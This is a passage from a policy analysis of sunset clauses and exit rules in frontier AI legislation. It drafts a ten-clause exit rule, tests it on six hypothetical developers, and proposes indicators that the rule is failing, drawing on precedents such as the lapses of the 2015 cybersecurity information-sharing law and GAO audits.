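The harm from the lapses is harder to measure. During the first one, the Department of Homeland Security kept its sharing platform running, but companies that used it had lost their protection. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) warned of legal uncertainty. Cybersecurity Dive reported in November 2025 that officials and experts feared the government was receiving less information. A company that held back a warning during those six weeks may have left others exposed without anyone outside the company knowing.

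Congress made the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That can protect a company that risked sharing information during a lapse, but it can't recover the warnings other companies withheld. A retroactive renewal would do even less for an AI law. Congress could not fairly punish a developer for failing to report a theft when no law required a report, and the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

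The repeated short renewals also make it hard for companies to plan, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes. A security executive quoted in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) calls them counterproductive.

### Do sunsets help lawmakers learn?

The main theoretical argument comes from *Temporary Legislation* (2007), by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen. A legislature that faces a new risk often has to act before it understands the risk. A temporary law lets it act now on poor information and decide again later on better information, so an early mistake need not last. It also shifts the burden from opponents, who would have to repeal a permanent law, to supporters, who have to pass the temporary law again to keep it. This makes a temporary law easier to enact, since doubters concede less, but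 harder to keep in force.

Gersen also argues that temporary laws can strengthen a legislature against the executive. An agency usually knows more about its programme than legislators do, and it has more reason to share what it knows if its authority is about to expire.

Sofia Ranchordás defends sunsets as a way to regulate innovation in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). Lawmakers can't foresee how a new technology will develop, so she wants them to treat some rules as provisional and evaluate them before deciding whether to keep them. She responds to critics who say temporary laws damage legal certainty by arguing that a permanent law can also become unpredictable once technology has made it outdated, and that a clear end date with a planned evaluation at least tells companies when to expect a change.

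Both arguments depend on someone gathering evidence before the sunset date. The June draft does little to ensure this, and the extensions of the cyber law show that a legislature can meet its deadline without learning anything.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen American states had one by the early 1980s. Under these laws, agencies closed on set dates unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Richard Kearney's survey, *Sunset* (1990), found that a dozen states had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of time and money, and legislatures closed few important agencies. Supporters point out that reviews also led to changes in agencies that survived, so counting closures understates the value of reviews. But it is hard to tell which of those changes would have happened anyway.

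Texas still has one of the most active systems, with a permanent staff and reviews that normally come every 12 years, but even there a deadline can go wrong. In 2019 legislators could not agree on a bill to move the work of the state's plumbing board to another agency, so the board was due to close, although no reviewer had concluded that Texas should stop licensing plumbers. The governor kept it open by executive order, using disaster powers connected with a hurricane two years earlier.

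This record supports sunsets with well-staffed reviews and long intervals between deadlines. It gives weaker support to a frontier AI law that expires after three years. But most state reviews concerned agencies whose work changed slowly, and AI may justify earlier reviews, even if it doesn't justify earlier expiry.

### The case against

Expiry by neglect is the best-documented danger. Suppose that Congress has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each renewal deadline. The chance that a law goes without a gap is then

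0.9^n

where n is the number of deadlines. A law with a three-year term faces three of them in its first nine years and has a 73 per cent chance of getting through without a gap. A law that needs yearly renewal faces nine and has a 39 per cent chance. Ninety per cent may be generous, since Congress missed the first two deadlines for the cyber law.

Blocking a renewal is also easier than passing a repeal. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That kind of obstruction would leave a permanent law in place but could cause a temporary one to expire.

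Each deadline gives companies another chance to lobby. Frontier developers are few and rich, and each would save a lot if the duties ended, while the benefit of avoiding an incident is spread across the public. A company could use the threat of expiry to weaken a law without opposing its renewal. Legislators may even prefer short renewals because they give interested companies a reason to keep donating. But sunsets can also reduce lobbying, since a company will pay less for a favourable clause that lasts three years than for a permanent one. This applies to the bar on state laws, which benefits developers.

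Uncertainty may harm audits most. Under the June draft, an auditor would have to apply for a licence, show its independence and hire specialists, and might then have only two years of assured business. Some good firms would probably not apply. A developer could also delay expensive security work in the final year, hoping the requirement would expire.

### Drafting the clause

Drafters first have to choose what happens if the legislature does nothing. If the whole law lapses, its opponents need only wait, and if the whole law continues, nobody has to decide anything. A mixed default, in which the duties to secure weights and report incidents continue but the audits and the bar on state laws end, would give both sides a reason to seek renewal. Companies would want the bar back, and supporters of oversight would want the audits back.

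As with an overdue exit application, the cheap duties are the safest to continue. By the earlier cost figures, a full set of duties for ten large developers is worth keeping if it lowers the annual chance of an incident by at least two percentage points, while weight security alone needs to lower it by only a tenth of a point.

The term should run from the day the main duties begin, so that a slow start does not use up the time for gathering evidence. An event can also trigger expiry. For example, the bar on state laws could end early if the federal regulator had licensed no auditors within 18 months. Outsiders should be able to tell when the event happened, because a clause that ends the law "when the risk has passed" would lead to years of litigation.

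Someone other than the regulator should carry out the review, since the regulator's future depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Government Accountability Office to report yearly on the market for independent assessors. The same office could assess the law as a whole. It should compare the incidents, audit findings and costs with what the law's supporters predicted, and list what each developer would stop doing if the law ended. The regulator should have to give the office confidential access to the evidence.

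A review is of little use if no vote follows. Congress can't bind its successors, but it can write a procedure that limits debate and guarantees a vote on a simple renewal. One senator's objection could then no longer block the vote, though either house could later change its own rules. Congress used this kind of procedure in 2025 to cancel the air pollution rule described earlier.

Dates need care as well. The cyber law expired on the last day of the government's financial year, and Congress put both completed renewals into spending bills, so a dispute over the budget also held up cybersecurity. An AI law should expire at another time of year. Drafters should also stagger the sunsets of unrelated provisions, so that one bad week cannot end them all, and keep the same date for provisions that depend on each other. A timetable might look like this:

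| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | frameworks and audits begin |
| 31 December 2031 | the Government Accountability Office reports on four years of evidence |
| 30 June 2032 | the regulator tells every developer which duties would end and which would continue |
| by 31 March 2033 | both houses vote on renewal |
| 30 June 2033 | audits and the bar on state laws end if Congress has not renewed them |

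One year's notice gives developers and auditors time to prepare and states time to reopen their own offices. The three months after the vote give the two houses time to settle their differences. If Congress decides against renewal, a developer should still finish any audit already under way, because the audit may reveal a danger that the remaining duties cover.

The last piece is a savings clause, which preserves specified rights and duties after a law ends. General federal law already preserves penalties incurred under a temporary statute unless the statute provides otherwise, but it does not clearly preserve continuing duties. The June draft requires a developer to keep an audit report for five years, but the section containing that duty lasts only three. A developer whose auditor finished on 1 June 2029 should keep the report until June 2034, but could argue on 1 January 2030 that it was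 free to destroy the report.

Data held by the government is at risk too. The draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests, but that exemption expires with the rest of the section. Other exemptions would probably protect trade secrets, but a developer should not have to depend on them to protect details of how it guards its weights. The savings clause should keep the confidentiality rules in force for as long as any agency holds the documents, and name the agency that takes over the documents if the regulator closes. It should also let officials finish open investigations and impose penalties for breaches that occurred before the sunset. Finally, it should settle whether states can punish conduct that took place while the bar was in force. The fairest rule is that they can't, because the developer was entitled to rely on the bar at the time.

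## A complete draft exit rule, tested on six developers

Clauses that work well alone can conflict when combined in one text. Even verb tense can affect whether a developer can leave coverage. New York's "has trained" makes the status permanent, but an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covered a person who "trains" a frontier model, a status that could arguably have ended the day after a training run. The draft below avoids both results by stating when coverage stops. Its numbers are illustrative.

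### The draft

1. A person who begins training a model with more than 10^26 operations comes under this law that day and remains under it until full exit. Affiliates count as one person. A developer that abandons its first run below that figure may leave by written notice.
2. A developer becomes large on 1 January after a year with revenue above $500 million, and stops being large on 1 January after a year below $400 million. Only affiliates that fund, train, hold or sell a frontier model count towards revenue.
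3. The lookback period is 24 months from the end of the developer's latest qualifying run. A qualifying run adds at least 5 × 10^25 operations to one model, in one stage or several.
4. During the lookback period, a senior officer signs an affirmation every 15 January, April, July and October. It covers every day since the last filing and plans for the next six months. The developer has 14 days to correct an incomplete affirmation. A missing one extends the period, and a false one restarts it and carries a fine of up to $10 million. After the period, the developer confirms its details yearly until full exit.
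5. A developer becomes inactive, and stops paying fees, when the lookback period has ended, it plans no qualifying run, and neither customers nor staff use its frontier models.
6. A developer that has affirmed inactivity must give notice within a week of deciding on a qualifying run and at least 30 days before it starts. Any developer must give 14 days' notice before returning a stored model to use or transferring weights or control of the company, and 30 days' notice before deleting its last copy.
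7. For large developers, yearly audits end with the lookback period, and the safety framework and risk assessments end when nobody uses the model. For every developer, the duty to guard a model's weights ends when it deletes its last known copy, or when a buyer accepts the duty in writing and the seller deletes its copies. Records last until ten years after release or five years after the security duty ends, whichever is later, but a developer may deposit an encrypted archive with the regulator instead. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection do not end.
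8. A developer may apply for full exit once the lookback period has ended and it holds no known copy. The regulator must decide within 90 days, and a release takes effect 30 days after publication. Silence counts as a refusal, which the developer may appeal. A developer that publishes its weights need not guard them, but may not apply until ten years after its last official version.
9. Anyone who controls the weights must guard them and report incidents, including a buyer, lender, administrator, host or university. Every developer must set aside $300,000 for this. If a developer becomes insolvent and no buyer accepts these duties within six months, the regulator may order deletion within 30 days.
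10. A higher compute threshold takes effect 180 days after publication and applies to later runs. The figure in clause 3 stays at half the threshold. If an earlier model falls below the new threshold, its developer must still guard it and report incidents until it passes the regulator's tests, but other duties for it end at once. They resume if it fails. A developer leaves when all its models have passed. The regulator may designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

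Clause 9 names universities because the New York State Senate's act exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research. Otherwise, a failing company could give its weights to one of these colleges, and nobody would have a duty to guard them.

| Number | Reason |
|---|---|
| 24-month lookback | longer than OpenAI's 14-month gap, with a margin for delays |
| exit at half the compute threshold | keeps developers that move to slightly smaller models |
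| $400 million revenue exit | stops small changes in revenue from switching duties on and off |
| quarterly affirmations | yearly ones would leave longer gaps between signed statements |
| 14 days for corrections | copies the Commerce Department's proposal |
| 30 days' notice of a run | about as long as the shortest likely frontier run |
| 14 days' notice of reuse or transfer | a guess at how long officials need to read the file |
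| 30 days' notice of deletion | lets investigators preserve evidence |
| 90 days to decide, 30 to take effect | prevents stalling, then allows a challenge |
| ten and five years for records | the first matches the EU code, the second covers long-lived models |
| $10 million fine | exceeds the $8 million needed at a one-in-five chance of discovery |
| $300,000 reserve | pays for two years of security and for storing records |
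| six months after insolvency | gives creditors time to find a buyer |
| 180 days before a threshold rises | gives officials time to test the models affected |

The 14-day correction period comes from the Federal Register (2024) text, which would have let the department demand further corrections, each due within 14 days, until a filing was complete.

### Six developers

Suppose that the rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ashby, Calder and Fenwick are large throughout, and the others start out small.

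| Developer | Latest run, and date it ended | On sale from | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 4 × 10^26, 31 March 2028 | 1 June 2028 | It stops training but earns $600 million a year from access until 31 December 2033. It deletes the model on 28 February 2034. |
| Birchwood | 2 × 10^26, 30 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 | This start-up stops selling on 31 December 2027, deletes the model on 15 January 2028 and moves into payroll software. |
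| Calder | 3 × 10^26, 31 January 2028 | 1 April 2028 | It begins another run on 1 October 2028, after an eight-month pause, and deletes the older model on 30 June 2029. |
| Dunmore | 2.5 × 10^26, 31 December 2027 | 1 March 2028 | An insurer with $40 billion of revenue buys the company on 1 July 2029, uses the model in-house until 31 December 2032 and deletes it a month later. |
| Elstow | 1.5 × 10^26, 30 September 2027 | 1 December 2027 | It becomes insolvent and closes its service on 15 March 2029, still holding the weights. No buyer appears. |
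| Fenwick | 4 × 10^26, 31 May 2028 | 1 August 2028 | It keeps selling. The threshold rises to 10^27 on 1 January 2029, and the model passes its tests on 15 March. |

The next table shows when each duty ends, assuming every developer applies for exit on the first possible day and the regulator takes its full 90 days. Incident reporting has no end date for any developer.

| Developer | Last quarterly affirmation | Audits | Framework and risk assessments | Weight security | Full exit | Records |
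|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 15 January 2030 | 31 March 2030 | 31 December 2033 | 28 February 2034 | 29 June 2034 | 28 February 2039 |
| Birchwood | 15 April 2029 | never owed | never owed | 15 January 2028 | 29 October 2029 | 1 September 2037 |
| Calder | continue | continue | continue | 30 June 2029, older model only | none | 1 April 2038, older model only |
| Dunmore | 15 October 2029 | never owed | 31 December 2032 | 31 January 2033 | 1 June 2033 | 1 March 2038 |
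| Elstow | 15 July 2029 | never owed | never owed | 15 October 2029 | 13 February 2030 | 1 December 2037 |
| Fenwick | 15 October 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 | 15 March 2029 | 15 March 2029 | 1 August 2038 |

Calder's result seems right. Its pause is a third of the lookback period, so the only thing it gains is the end of its security duty for a model it has actually deleted. If its board approves the new run on 20 August 2028, the regulator will hear about it by 27 August.

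Fenwick's result also seems right, because a test has shown that its model lacks the dangers listed in the law. But if Fenwick trained another model of the same size in 2030, the law would cover it only if the regulator designated it.

Dunmore becomes large on 1 January 2030, the day after its lookback period ends. It therefore has to write a safety framework for a model that its new owner's staff use every day. That is reasonable, but Dunmore never has an audit. Ashby has a similar problem, and one change can fix both.

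### Three changes

Ashby's audits stop in March 2030, but customers keep using the model for another three years and nine months. An outside auditor would check how Ashby guards the weights and handles incidents as well as how it trains, so clause 7 should end audits when the lookback period ends or when the model is last used, whichever is later. Ashby's audits would then last until 31 December 2033, and Dunmore would owe them from 2030 to 2032. Nothing would change for Birchwood and Elstow, which are never large, for Calder, whose audits continue anyway, or for Fenwick, whose audits end when the threshold rises.

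The records rule needs no such change for Ashby. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois requires developers to keep audit reports while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. Under that rule, Ashby's duty to keep records would end on 31 December 2038, two months earlier than under the draft.

Birchwood waits too long. It has no model after 15 January 2028, but it can't leave until late October 2029 and must sign affirmations about a business it has abandoned. Cutting the lookback period to 12 months for everyone would help, but at a price:

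| Developer | Effect of a 12-month lookback |
|---|---|
| Ashby | quarterly affirmations stop a year earlier, while it is still selling |
| Birchwood | leaves on 29 October 2028 |
| Calder | no change, but a delay of just over four months would let the period expire |
| Dunmore | the period ends before the sale, so the insurer signs no quarterly affirmations |
| Elstow | its last quarterly affirmation comes eight months before its insolvency |
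| Fenwick | no change |

Elstow is the worst case, since a regulator would want to hear more often from a company in financial trouble. A better change is to allow the 12-month period only for a developer that has deleted every known copy and given up any large cluster. Birchwood would still leave in October 2028, and the other five would keep their dates, because Ashby, Dunmore and Elstow delete their models only after 24 months have passed, and Calder and Fenwick are still in the business. Birchwood could rent computers and start again after leaving, but a run above 10^26 operations would bring it back under the law. A run between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 would not, which seems acceptable for a company with no old model to build on.

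An administrator holds Elstow's weights for seven months, and the people who knew how to protect them have probably found other jobs. The reserve pays for storage and locks, but it can't replace those people. If the regulator could order deletion after two months, the weights would be gone by 14 June 2029. With the shorter lookback for developers that have deleted everything, Elstow would leave on 13 October 2029, four months earlier than before. The administrator could deposit the records with the regulator and dissolve the company.

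This change doesn't affect the other five developers, because none is insolvent. But if Ashby had failed in 2031, its creditors would have had two months to sell a model that earned $600 million a year. A court should be able to extend the deadline while a named buyer completes its checks.

### Signs that the rule is failing

A company may leave oversight and return under another name. In American trucking, firms that do this to hide a bad safety record are called chameleon carriers. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), by the GAO, Congress's auditors, compared new applicants' details with those of older firms that had a reason to hide. It found 759 suspicious matches in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of the matched applicants, 18 per cent had severe crashes, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants. The regulator was then vetting only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 per cent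 of new applicants, and it extended the checks to all applicants only in 2016. An AI regulator will have so few applicants that it can check each one's owners, senior staff and models against those of firms that have left, from the start.

Affirmations can also go unchecked. In 2015 GAO examined the chemical security programme that later lapsed. Facilities calculated how far a toxic cloud could cause serious harm, and officials used that distance to help decide which sites were high-risk. They did not verify it for sites they had left out of the high-risk group for toxic releases. GAO estimated that more than 2,700 of 6,400 facilities, or 44 per cent, had misreported the distance. A facility that reported too short a distance could therefore have been left out of the high-risk group and never had its figure verified. By the time of GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), the department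 had added a review of self-reported data. Affirmations from inactive AI developers could also go unchecked, because a busy regulator will check active developers first.

Compulsory renewal removes defunct entries from a register, but it also removes some that are still active. The FDA, the US food and drug regulator, treats a food facility's registration as expired unless the owner renews it by the end of each even-numbered year. After the 2020 deadline, the register fell by 25 per cent, from 241,567 facilities to 182,147, according to Food Safety News' *Food facility registrations with FDA are down worldwide for 2021* (2021). A company that handles registrations told the site that many owners learn of their removal only when officials detain a shipment at the border. AI models don't go through border checks, so a developer that forgot to renew might never find out.

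The hardest failure to detect is a company's failure to file at all. EHS Today's *EPA Inspector General* describes an audit of an EPA programme that requires plans for preventing chemical accidents. The EPA had no procedure for identifying missing plans. Auditors looked at 62 high-risk facilities in five states that might have needed a plan, and 48 had not filed one.

A regulator could check for these and other signs every year:

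| Sign | What to count | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| repeated exits and returns | returns within three years, matched by owners, senior staff and models | any developer returns twice |
| unchecked affirmations | affirmations compared with cloud providers' records | any developer goes a year without a check |
| dead entries | entries without a yearly confirmation | any stays unconfirmed for 90 days |
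| missing names | developers that outside researchers place above the threshold | any is absent from the register |
| runs just below the exit threshold | runs using 4–5 × 10^25 operations, and runs using 5–6 × 10^25 | the lower group is much larger |
| approval by habit | applications refused or sent back for more evidence | there are none in three years |
| no way out | developers with no model that are still waiting for a decision | any waits more than 90 days |
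| exits by threshold | developers released by an increase before their models passed | there are any |

Counts are more useful here than percentages, since one bad entry on a register of 20 is 5 per cent. The regulator should publish the counts so that outsiders can notice a problem it has missed or would prefer to ignore. In New York, the counts could go into the annual report that the AI office must produce from January 2028. That report must also recommend any changes the act needs.
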